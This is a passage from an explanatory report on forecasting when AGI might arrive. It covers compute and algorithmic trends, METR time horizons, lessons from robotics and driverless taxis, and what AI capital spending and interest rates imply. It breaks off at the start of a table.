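Even a sound trend can mislead if technology sometimes jumps. AI Impacts looked for such jumps in 38 historical trends and published its results in 2020. It found ten events that each produced more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate. The first transatlantic telegraph cable did this for the speed of sending a message across the ocean, nuclear weapons for explosive power per kilogram, and a ceramic discovered in 1987 for the temperature at which materials superconduct. Another 53 produced jumps of at least ten years' worth.

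These counts overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts partly chose trends in which someone had already suggested a jump. Many of the jumps came when engineers switched to an entirely different method, such as using the telegraph instead of ships to carry messages. A forecaster can't rule out a similar jump in AI, but the study gives little reason to expect one in any particular year.

### The trends in 2026

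AI forecasts now rely mostly on three measurements, one of which is training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used for the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Chip prices fell far more slowly than compute grew, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips and running them for longer.

Another is algorithmic efficiency. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months. The range is 5 to 14 months, which means the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. The central estimate is close to the 200 percent in Alexander's retrospective.

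Forecasters multiply growth in training compute by gains in algorithmic efficiency to get growth in "effective compute". If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows more than 13-fold a year, or tenfold about every eleven months. At this rate, it would grow from Cotra's lowest anchor to her highest in 15 years rather than 78. This is one reason people who disagree wildly about how much compute AGI requires can now give fairly similar dates. But to turn the trend into a date, forecasters must still assume that some amount of effective compute is enough for AGI, and that nothing else, such as a missing kind of training data, will hold it back.

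The newest measurement is meant to avoid this assumption by tracking what systems can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released about two and a half years later. It found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates by others put the doubling time nearer four months.

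In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which it had tested in March, at 16 hours or more. The table extends the trend from 16 hours to tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours).

| Doubling time | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | early 2027 | late 2027 |
| 4 months | spring 2027 | mid-2028 |
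| 196 days | early 2028 | late 2029 |

The dates are close together because only seven doublings separate 16 hours from a working year. Measurement errors matter little for the same reason. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent, or about a month of progress at the fastest rate.

None of these is a date for AGI. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The trend has now passed that limit, so nobody knows whether it still holds. A 50 percent success rate also means that the system fails half the time, and its horizon is shorter when METR requires 80 percent. The tasks are self-contained and have results that METR can score clearly, whereas much cognitive work depends on knowing an organisation and its history, or on judging whether a result is good. A forecaster who uses this trend to date AGI has to assume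 that long software tasks are representative of all cognitive work.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a narrower assumption. It uses METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The method keeps much of Cotra's structure but replaces the biological anchor with a measurement of AI systems. In August 2026 the group reported that its timelines had shortened slightly. An Automated Coder would still be well short of AGI, and the group needs further assumptions about how much it would speed up research.

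Hardly anyone outside the groups that build these models has tested them. Sarma and colleagues think independent teams should challenge the models' assumptions and compare old predictions with results, as they do for climate models. Alexander's review of Cotra's report is a rare example of such a comparison, and the evidence needed to write it took more than five years to accumulate.

### What could bend the curves

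Predictions that chips would stop improving also have a poor record. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers warned that features on a chip could not get much smaller than 3 micrometres, barely more than the wavelength of the light used to print them. Moravec recounts that manufacturers switched to shorter wavelengths, lower voltages and better insulators, many of which had existed in laboratories for years. Similar warnings appeared in 1996, when features were approaching 0.1 micrometres, but chips kept improving.

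The inventor Ray Kurzweil turned this pattern into a theory. He accepts that every technology levels off, but argues that a new one always takes over, so overall progress stays exponential. Computing has moved from gears to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microchips. But that is only four transitions, and they don't guarantee another before the present technology reaches its limits.

Energy is a firmer limit than feature size. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that chips of the present type could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as they were in 2023. Training compute growing 4.5-fold a year would grow 200-fold in three and a half years. Chip efficiency improves much more slowly, so most of the growth has to come from more chips and more electricity. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that power and chip supplies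 would allow a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, which would more or less sustain the trend until then.

Compute can't keep growing this fast for long afterwards, because even a large economy has only so much money and electricity to give to one project. Suppose compute then grows by 40 percent a year, about what a fixed budget would allow if hardware performance per dollar doubled every two years. Suppose also that algorithms improve at the slow end of the estimated range, since researchers need compute to test new ideas. Each tenfold increase in effective compute would then take two and a half years instead of eleven months. Cotra's 2022 forecast follows a similar pattern, with the probability of transformative AI rising by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only one point a year in the 2040s. On this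 view, if AGI doesn't arrive while compute is growing rapidly, it could take much longer than a straight extrapolation would suggest.

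## What does robotics show about the gap between a demonstration and dependable work?

An AI system with a 16-hour time horizon still fails half of its 16-hour tasks, a failure rate few employers would accept from a worker. Robotics has the longest record of how engineers turn a machine that sometimes works into one that people can depend on. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls hearing a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a motorway outside Munich. Almost forty years later, driverless taxis carry passengers in 15 American cities, and Brooks still doesn't consider them fully driverless. AGI doesn't need a body, so forecasters have to work out how much of that delay came from the physical world and how much would hold back any machine that works unsupervised.

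### Moravec's paradox

Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could already match adults on intelligence tests and at draughts, but couldn't see or move about as well as a one-year-old. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox because most people had expected the opposite, given that chess takes years of study while almost anyone can pick up a cup.

Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to make animals extremely good at seeing and moving, while abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old. Reasoning feels difficult to us because our brains are poorly adapted to it, a handicap that machines don't share. Brooks made a similar argument in "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990), which Antoine Buteau quotes in his notes on Brooks. Evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, whereas people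 invented writing only about 5,000 years ago.

This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Evolution never selected for algebra, so we can't infer much about how hard algebra is from its late arrival. The paradox also depends on which tasks people compare, since many tasks are hard for both people and machines, or easy for both, and nobody finds those surprising.

A rival explanation is that robots lack data. Developers trained language models on text that people had already put online, but nobody had made a comparable record of the forces people feel and apply with their hands. If that is the obstacle, companies can pay people to produce the recordings, and robots may improve quickly. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Brooks argues that companies are collecting the wrong data, since current training methods ignore weight, inertia and touch, and so treat a robot like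 a character in a video game.

The results of 2025 and 2026 support only part of the paradox. Perception no longer fits it neatly, because machines now see well enough to drive through San Francisco, but movement and touch still fit. AI systems can complete software tasks that take a skilled person two working days, but in the summer of 2026 Brooks knew of no laboratory robot that could find its way around an ordinary cluttered home with steps. A four-year-old can do that on a first visit, and can open and close doors with unfamiliar handles.

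### Industrial robots

Factories got dependable work from early robots by making the robots' surroundings predictable. The first industrial robot, Unimate, started work in 1961 at a General Motors plant in New Jersey, where it lifted hot castings out of a machine. The castings always arrived in the same place, so the robot could repeat one movement without seeing anything.

Robots of this kind can be extremely dependable. Rethink Robotics, Brooks's former company, sold one to a factory in Oregon. It had run for 35,236 hours, equivalent to about four years of continuous operation, when its owner shut it down in late 2025.

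Industrial robots still took decades to spread. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, counted 5 million in use in 2025, 64 years after Unimate (IFR, 2026). Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, up 11 percent from 2024. According to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025), the 542,000 installed in 2024 were more than double the number ten years earlier, and 74 percent of them went to Asia. Installations that double in ten years grow about 7 percent a year, far slower than training compute has grown.

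Fewer robots are sold for use outside factories, but sales are growing faster. Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24 percent more than the year before. Of those, 117,000 were for moving goods in transport and logistics, which also doesn't require hands.

### Self-driving cars

Engineers can't rearrange a city to suit a driverless car, as they can a factory to suit a robot. Early progress made this seem a minor difficulty. In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles over 142 miles of desert, and the best one covered just over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and in 2007 six completed 60 miles of mock city streets with other traffic.

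By 2017 car and technology executives were promising self-driving cars within a few years. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty such predictions. Eighteen had deadlines in or before 2025, and all of them missed. By his count, none had come true even by January 2026. He doesn't accept a car that sometimes asks a remote human for help, so someone more lenient might say that a few came true late.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, came closest. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, thirteen years after the last DARPA race. In early 2023 it reported its first million miles with nobody at the wheel (Waymo, 2023).

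Waymo's ridership then grew fivefold a year for two years. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, and noted that at this rate Waymo would probably reach a million by early 2026. Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report, gives 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, so ridership only doubled over those eleven months. People who extrapolated from the demonstrations of 2007 were much too early, and anyone who extrapolated from the first years of commercial success was also too early, though by less.

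Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reported in October that Waymo was operating in 15 American cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in some newer cities. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, while Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips, or 900 times as many.

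Waymo doesn't appear to be profitable either. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo, along with other businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Investors are still willing to fund Waymo's expansion. It raised $16 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, and borrowed another $5 billion in October.

### Why the last stretch takes longest

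Suppose a robot has to complete 100 steps to tidy a kitchen, and each step succeeds 99 percent of the time. If the failures are independent and any one of them ruins the job, then

chance of finishing = 0.99^100 = 37 percent

To finish the job 99 percent of the time, the robot must succeed at each step 99.99 percent of the time. It has to make a hundredth as many mistakes, though someone watching a single step would hardly notice the difference. A short demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a machine can do a long job.

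Correcting mistakes helps a great deal. If the robot detects and corrects nine out of ten of its errors, only 0.1 percent of steps fail permanently, and it finishes the kitchen 90 percent of the time. But some errors, such as dropping a glass, can't be corrected.

Waymo's cars recover partly by stopping and asking a person for advice. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that people believed this happened every few miles. Figures from California's regulator suggest it is much rarer. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 such stops over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026. That is one every 206 miles, or about four for every 100 rides, though the count may miss cases where a car got advice without stopping.

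Relying on staff to help driverless cars can fail when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Although each car was behaving much as its designers intended, cars sat blocking junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

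Rare situations are also hard to prepare for because engineers seldom see them. In 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, enough to encounter a once-in-a-million-miles event about once. Waymo's cars now drive far enough in California alone to encounter one about 33 times a quarter. A company has to put many cars on the road to learn about most of the strange cases, but it shouldn't do that until the cars can handle them.

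A single incident can also end a company. General Motors' Cruise ran a driverless service in San Francisco before Waymo dominated the market. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and Cruise was not fully open about the incident. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024. Waymo has had setbacks too. It took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and began returning them at the end of July.

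Even a safe car is slow to prove its safety, because serious crashes are rare. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. If it has no fatal crashes at all, the distance needed to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers is

miles needed = −ln(1 − confidence) / human death rate per mile

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars twelve and a half years if they drove day and night at 25 miles an hour. Any death would raise the number of miles required, and after a major software change, the miles already driven may no longer be good evidence of safety. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not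 prove safety before release.

Waymo has now driven about that far, reporting more than 270 million driverless miles by June 2026. It also reports 95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its figures imply about 3 such crashes instead of about 58. These are the company's own calculations, but Quartz (2026) notes that the research has passed peer review and that Waymo has to report crashes to federal authorities. The evidence on injuries is strong, at least for the mapped city roads where most of the driving took place. Waymo hasn't driven far enough to provide strong evidence on deaths, because average human drivers would have had only about three deaths in that distance.

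### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has made the best-documented attempt to forecast this kind of delay. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel, and he has scored them every year since. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year. The table combines his dates with his latest verdicts, from the January scorecard and *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in summer 2026.

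| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo came close by the end of 2024, with remote helpers |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo was in 15 cities by October 2026 |
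| Laboratory robot that carries a package from a van into a house | No earlier than 2025 | No demonstration |
| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | No demonstration of even one task that works repeatedly |
| Dexterous robot hands on general sale | 2030 to 2040 | Slow progress |

His clearest miss is the taxi service, which he had not expected for another eight years. He doesn't fully concede it, because the service uses remote helpers and sometimes drops him some way from his house. His objection about the helpers has some basis, since he had predicted a "driverless" service, which most people in 2018 took to mean no human help. But passengers care more about whether the car arrives, and by that standard he was far too pessimistic.

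He also underestimated Waymo's expansion. In January, and again in the summer, he argued that Waymo would have to go from ten cities to 50 in 2027 to prove him wrong. By October it had already reached 15. It would still have to more than triple that number in 2027, so he will probably be right about the date.

Brooks says his predictions held up pretty well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. That scoring is generous, because a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if something happens too soon. A forecaster who answered "no earlier than 2100" for every item would have done nearly as well. The scorecard is good evidence that the executives' dates were wrong, but weaker evidence that Brooks can predict when something will happen. He also got some of those dates wrong. He expected a conversational agent with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, and says it still isn't.

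### Humanoid robots

In March 2025 Brooks predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use would "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". Investors are betting heavily against him. Figure, a Californian company, said in September 2025 that it had raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion.

The evidence of useful work is thin and comes mostly from the companies. Figure says its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours over eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts. If so, Brooks goes too far when he says humanoids have demonstrated no practical work. But ordinary industrial robots have loaded parts since the 1960s, and the old Rethink robot in Oregon ran 28 times as long as Figure's. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) says humanoids must match conventional machines on speed, energy use and maintenance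 costs to compete in factories.

Humanoids are supposed to do better in places that nobody has arranged for robots, and Brooks's objections are stronger there. He says that companies release videos of robots handling objects by themselves, but that a person controls the robot remotely whenever it handles objects in front of a live audience. The companies' plans for private homes also depend on remote operators. He adds that batteries last minutes rather than hours and that a fallen robot needs help to get up. An ordinary factory robot has a red button that cuts its power, but a walking robot may fall on someone if its motors stop. Makers can reduce the danger by building lighter robots, but these are too weak to help an old person out of bed.

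Brooks has a stake in this argument, because his current company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled robots to warehouses. But some of his competitors agree with him. He quotes a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article in which the technology chief of Agility Robotics, a humanoid maker, said the company was still trying to figure out how to make a humanoid that does useful work.

General robot-control models are the main reason for thinking that this could change soon. They work somewhat like language models, but they turn camera images and an instruction into movements, so the same model can attempt many tasks. Independent tests are scarce. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested π0, a model from Physical Intelligence, in their own laboratory, and it managed simple tasks in roughly 20 to 50 percent of attempts. That is remarkable for a robot in an unfamiliar room, and no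 earlier system could have done it, but it is far below the 99.99 percent that a hundred-step job requires.

Manufacturing sets another limit. One chief executive has said his company's humanoids will be in 10 percent of American households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, more than two and a half times the number of industrial robots worldwide.

### How much of this applies to AGI

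Much of the delay in robotics came from problems that software avoids. A car gets one attempt at a junction, while a coding agent can try the same problem many times and discard its failures. If each attempt independently has a 50 percent chance of success, ten attempts will produce at least one correct answer 99.9 percent of the time, and the agent can select it if a computer can recognise a correct answer. Developers can also copy a finished program at almost no cost, whereas Waymo has to buy more cars to expand its fleet.

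Brooks thinks that software also spreads slowly, typically taking twenty years or more. His example is the operating system Unix, which began in 1969 and reached most of the world's servers and phones only decades later, through its descendant Linux. ChatGPT spread much faster, but firms may still need twenty years to reorganise around a program.

Longer tasks give AI agents more chances to fail, just as they do robots. An agent that works alone for a week takes thousands of steps, and an early error can spoil everything that follows. Retrying doesn't help when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, as with a business plan or a medical diagnosis, or when the agent has already sent the money or deleted the files.

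Measurements of AI systems give a rough idea of how long software might take to get from demonstration to dependable work. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task and completes 16-hour tasks half the time, it reaches 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes. To be that reliable over 16 hours, it needs a time horizon 69 times as long, which is about six doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes about two years. The assumption of a constant failure rate is crude, and the trend may not continue, but the estimate is far shorter than the thirteen years between the last DARPA race and the first public driverless taxis.

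Self-driving cars may also be too pessimistic a comparison. People cite them because the industry's promises failed so publicly, and rarely cite the parts of AI that arrived early. Surveyed AI researchers have moved their forecasts much earlier since 2022, which suggests that progress was faster than they expected.

The comparison is still useful against forecasts that treat a first success as the arrival of AGI. An AI that matches people must also match their reliability. If a person has to check everything it produces, the checking is part of its cost. Waymo's record suggests that the system needn't be perfect if it usually recognises when it is in trouble and rarely needs help. Current AI models often state wrong answers confidently, so recognising trouble may be harder for them than for a car that can simply stop.

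### Definitions that include physical work

The record of robotics matters far more if AGI has to do physical work. Hendrycks and his co-authors test only cognitive abilities, and Cotra's 2023 forecast was about jobs that people can do entirely from home. OpenAI's charter is ambiguous, because "most economically valuable work" taken literally includes plumbing and nursing, but a system might do more than half of all such work, by value, without doing any physical tasks. The researchers' survey includes physical work in both its questions, so the need for robots can't explain the gap between its two dates.

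If AGI is defined to include both cognitive and physical work, its date depends on whichever ability comes later. This makes a large difference to people who expect AGI soon. Someone who expects machines to match human thinking by 2030 and accepts Brooks's view of robot hands must put this broader kind of AGI after 2036. If they instead expected human-level thinking in 2060, they might not need to change the date, because engineers would have had three more decades to improve the hands.

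The two dates also affect each other. An AGI without a body could design better hands and write better control software, which would shorten the wait for capable robots. It would still have to test those hands on real objects, and somebody would have to build the factories to make them.

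## What does the money going into AI say about when AGI could arrive?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $16 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026, mostly on data centres and chips. Waymo raised $16 billion in total in February 2026, which was a huge sum for a robotics company. Money on this scale could bring AGI closer, because it pays for the compute and researchers that developers need. It may also reflect how soon investors expect very powerful AI. But spending can't keep doubling for long, so some forecasters think AGI is more likely to arrive in any given year before about 2030 than in any given year after.

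### What companies are spending

Five American companies, the four above and Oracle, account for most AI capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets. According to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), they spent about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, and will probably spend more than $800 billion in 2026. The table uses slightly lower figures from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), which counts Microsoft's spending by fiscal years ending in June and Oracle's by fiscal years ending in May.

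| Year | Capex of the five firms | Relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The percentages exaggerate AI's share of the American economy, because they compare worldwide spending with American GDP and include things like Amazon's warehouses. Epoch AI's stricter measure counts only spending within the United States on data-centre construction, networking equipment, and computers beyond what the earlier trend would predict. By this measure, AI investment was about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026 (Juniewicz, 2026, *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*).

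Spending has kept rising since then. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four largest spenders had more than $210 billion in capital spending in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and that they plan to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year. Bank of America expects the largest data-centre companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). SpaceX plans to increase its spending from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a *Financial Times* report.

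Revenue is growing even faster, but from a much lower base. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reports another $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. In CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*, Van Nieuwerburgh puts the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion. That is about an eighth of what the five firms will spend on capex in 2026. Those five firms also rent computing power to thousands of other customers, so the developers' revenue is only part of what the data centres earn.

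### A bigger boom than the railways?

Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia University, estimates that spending on America's AI data centres will average 3.63 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. He starts with the cost of one large 200-megawatt campus. The building costs about $2.2 billion, the power infrastructure $0.4 billion and the computing equipment $5.6 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt.

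The United States has about 57 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, and he estimates that American companies will complete another 183 gigawatts by 2032. At $41 billion per gigawatt, this would cost about $7.5 trillion. Their spending by 2032 on another 118 gigawatts, due for completion later, would bring the total to $10.3 trillion.

The table compares this projection with earlier American investment booms. It includes the figures from Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft because several of them had changed by September. The September figure for railways comes from Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption*. The other historical figures in the September column are rounded and come from press reports by CNA and IPM, in *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history*.

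| Boom | Average share of GDP a year, March draft | September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Canals, early 19th century | not given | about 1% or less |
| Railways, 1870–1890 | 2.4% (from 1865) | 2.24% |
| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% | about 1% |
| Interstate highways, 1956–1973 | 1.6% | about 1% |
| Telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003 | 0.8% | about 1% |
| AI, 2025–2032 (projection) | 2.8% | 3.63% |

The figures for the earlier booms are actual spending, while most of the AI figure is projected spending on unbuilt data centres. If AI investment is 1.2 percent of GDP in 2025 and 2.4 percent in 2026, as in the Wachters' generous series, it will have to average about 4.2 percent over the following six years to meet the projection. The projection rose by almost a third between March and September, even though Van Nieuwerburgh lowered the capacity he expected by 2032 from 200 to 183 gigawatts.

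The comparison with railways is also uneven because, as IPM notes, the railway figure covers construction but not the trains. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and excluding it too would cut AI's share to about 1.2 percent of GDP, roughly half the railways' share. The railway boom also lasted much longer. Railway spending totaled about 45 percent of one year's GDP over twenty years, while AI spending would total about 29 percent over eight.

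AI could therefore become the most intense of these booms, but we can't predict from its size alone when AGI will arrive. Railway investors paid for more of a technology that already worked. Some of the money going into AI also pays for more of existing tools, such as chatbots and coding tools, but some funds attempts to build abilities that no system has yet.

### How much of the money buys research

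Developers use compute both to build new models and to run existing ones for customers. Only the first use directly helps them invent AGI, so the split matters more for forecasting than the total.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. These totals cover serving customers as well as research and training. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's revenue was $1.16 billion, about half of what it spent on compute. Unless serving customers cost more than they paid, at least half of that spending must have gone to research and training.

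The split between research and serving customers is harder to work out for 2026. If running the models cost Anthropic 20 cents per dollar of revenue, it spent about $3.3 billion on serving customers and had $5.7 billion left for research. If it cost 40 cents, Anthropic had only $2.4 billion left for research, barely more than its entire compute bill a year earlier. A company's spending on compute can therefore nearly quadruple while its research compute grows much less.

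Serving customers still helps research indirectly, because the revenue pays for it. Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. It is also in no immediate danger of running out of money. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, by Mowshowitz's reading of its filing. But it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute, far more than it could pay for without much higher revenue.

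Extra money also can't always buy computing capacity quickly. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that getting permits and a grid connection for a large site can take several years. If companies compete for the same chips and power, some of the extra money raises prices instead of buying more compute.

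### What the spending implies about beliefs

Companies wouldn't spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres unless they expected to earn it back. Wachter and Wachter use this to estimate what the companies must believe. In their model, a firm adds capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return that investors require. With a standard formula for production, this gives

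best capital stock = productivity × a constant

The constant depends on depreciation, the required return and the chance of further jumps in productivity. If productivity rises 2.7-fold and the constant stays the same, the firm should have 2.7 times as much capital. The Wachters run this calculation in reverse and find that the spending they project up to 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises by a factor of about 2.7.

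That increase alone would add about 5 percentage points to American GDP by 2030. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who based his estimate on the tasks AI can do, expected it to raise total factor productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. The companies are spending as if AI will matter far more than he thought.

The Wachters also consider more extreme scenarios, in which further productivity jumps add as much as 58 percentage points to GDP by 2030. But the spending data don't show that companies expect these scenarios. The Wachters assume a 50 percent yearly chance of another jump during a two-year window, partly because that figure represents the greatest possible uncertainty. This assumption shouldn't count as evidence for early AGI.

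Even the factor of 2.7 may overstate what companies believe. A firm may invest because it fears losing customers to a rival, even when the industry as a whole would earn more if everyone spent less. Google, in a similar position, has added AI answers to its search engine because people might otherwise take their questions to a competitor's chatbot, although these answers earn less from advertising than ordinary links do. The model also relies on a total for 2027 that the Wachters assembled themselves, since none of the companies had issued formal guidance for that year.

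Shareholders seem less sure than managers that the spending will pay off. The four largest spenders lost about $900 billion in market value after reporting third-quarter results in October 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow (the money left after capital spending) of minus $45.2 billion, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) attributes the fall in share prices partly to weak growth in search, advertising and online shopping, so doubts about AI were not the only cause.

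Other investors are still very optimistic. According to press reports, Anthropic is expected to be worth between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion when it lists its shares, which is 22 to 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Buyers at that price must expect its revenue to grow enormously, but they needn't expect AGI, since a company could earn that much from AI that does only part of people's work.

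### The argument from interest rates

Interest rates might be a better guide, because they depend on what people expect for the whole economy rather than for a few companies. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and developed it in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They expect transformative AI either to speed up economic growth dramatically or to cause human extinction.

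Both outcomes should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. If people expect to be much richer later, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If they expect to be dead, they have no reason to save at all. In either case lenders would have to offer more to attract savings. Economists usually write this as

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + *θ* × yearly growth in consumption

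Here *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Suppose impatience is 1 percent, *θ* is 1, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and there is no risk of extinction. The real interest rate is then 3 percent. If everyone were certain that growth would jump to 20 percent fifteen years from now, average growth over the next thirty years would be 11 percent, and a thirty-year loan should pay about 12 percent a year.

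When Chow and his co-authors wrote their post, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Anyone who believed markets were wrong could in principle profit by borrowing cheaply before others noticed.

Low rates are good evidence that investors aren't nearly certain of transformative AI, but poor evidence that they dismiss it. Lenders care most about the outcomes in which repayment will be valuable to them. If they think there is a chance *p* that repayment will be worthless by the time a loan ends in *T* years, because everyone is either dead or fabulously rich, the yearly rate rises by only

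−ln(1 − *p*) / *T*

A 10 percent chance of transformative AI within thirty years adds 0.35 percentage points to the interest rate on a thirty-year loan, and a 50 percent chance adds 2.3 points. An increase of 0.35 points would be very hard to detect among the other things that move interest rates, such as government borrowing, so a 10 percent forecast doesn't seriously conflict with the rates in the bond market.

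Uncertainty about AI may weaken the effect further, because nervous investors will accept a lower return on safe assets. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the prospect of AI-driven growth raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point, but raises the extra return investors demand for holding shares by about three points.

Faster growth might not raise interest rates much anyway. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If AI merely gives people more of what they already buy, each extra purchase matters less to them and they have less reason to save. But if it leads to new products that people badly want, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, they might save more now to afford them. Workers who expect AGI to replace them might also save more, because they would have to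 live on their investments.

The effect of extinction risk on behaviour is also doubtful. Few people who fear a catastrophe are sure it will happen, and those who borrow heavily will have to repay the money if it doesn't. People who fear a catastrophe may plan for the outcomes in which they survive, since their savings matter only then.

Some of these objections would also apply if interest rates rose. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes how AI companies are borrowing more as their capital spending outgrows their cash flow. Heavy borrowing can push up rates even if nobody expects AGI, so interest rates can at most be evidence against the claim that markets confidently expect transformative AI soon.

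### How long can spending keep growing?

The capex of the five firms will roughly double in 2026. If it kept growing at that rate, it would soon become implausibly large. The table below starts from the Wachters' forecast for 2026 and uses their assumption that American GDP grows by 3 percent a year. In the middle column, capex keeps growing at the 2026 rate of 98 percent a year. In the right-hand column, it grows by 44 percent a year, the rate they expect for 2027.

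| Year | 98% growth a year | 44% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
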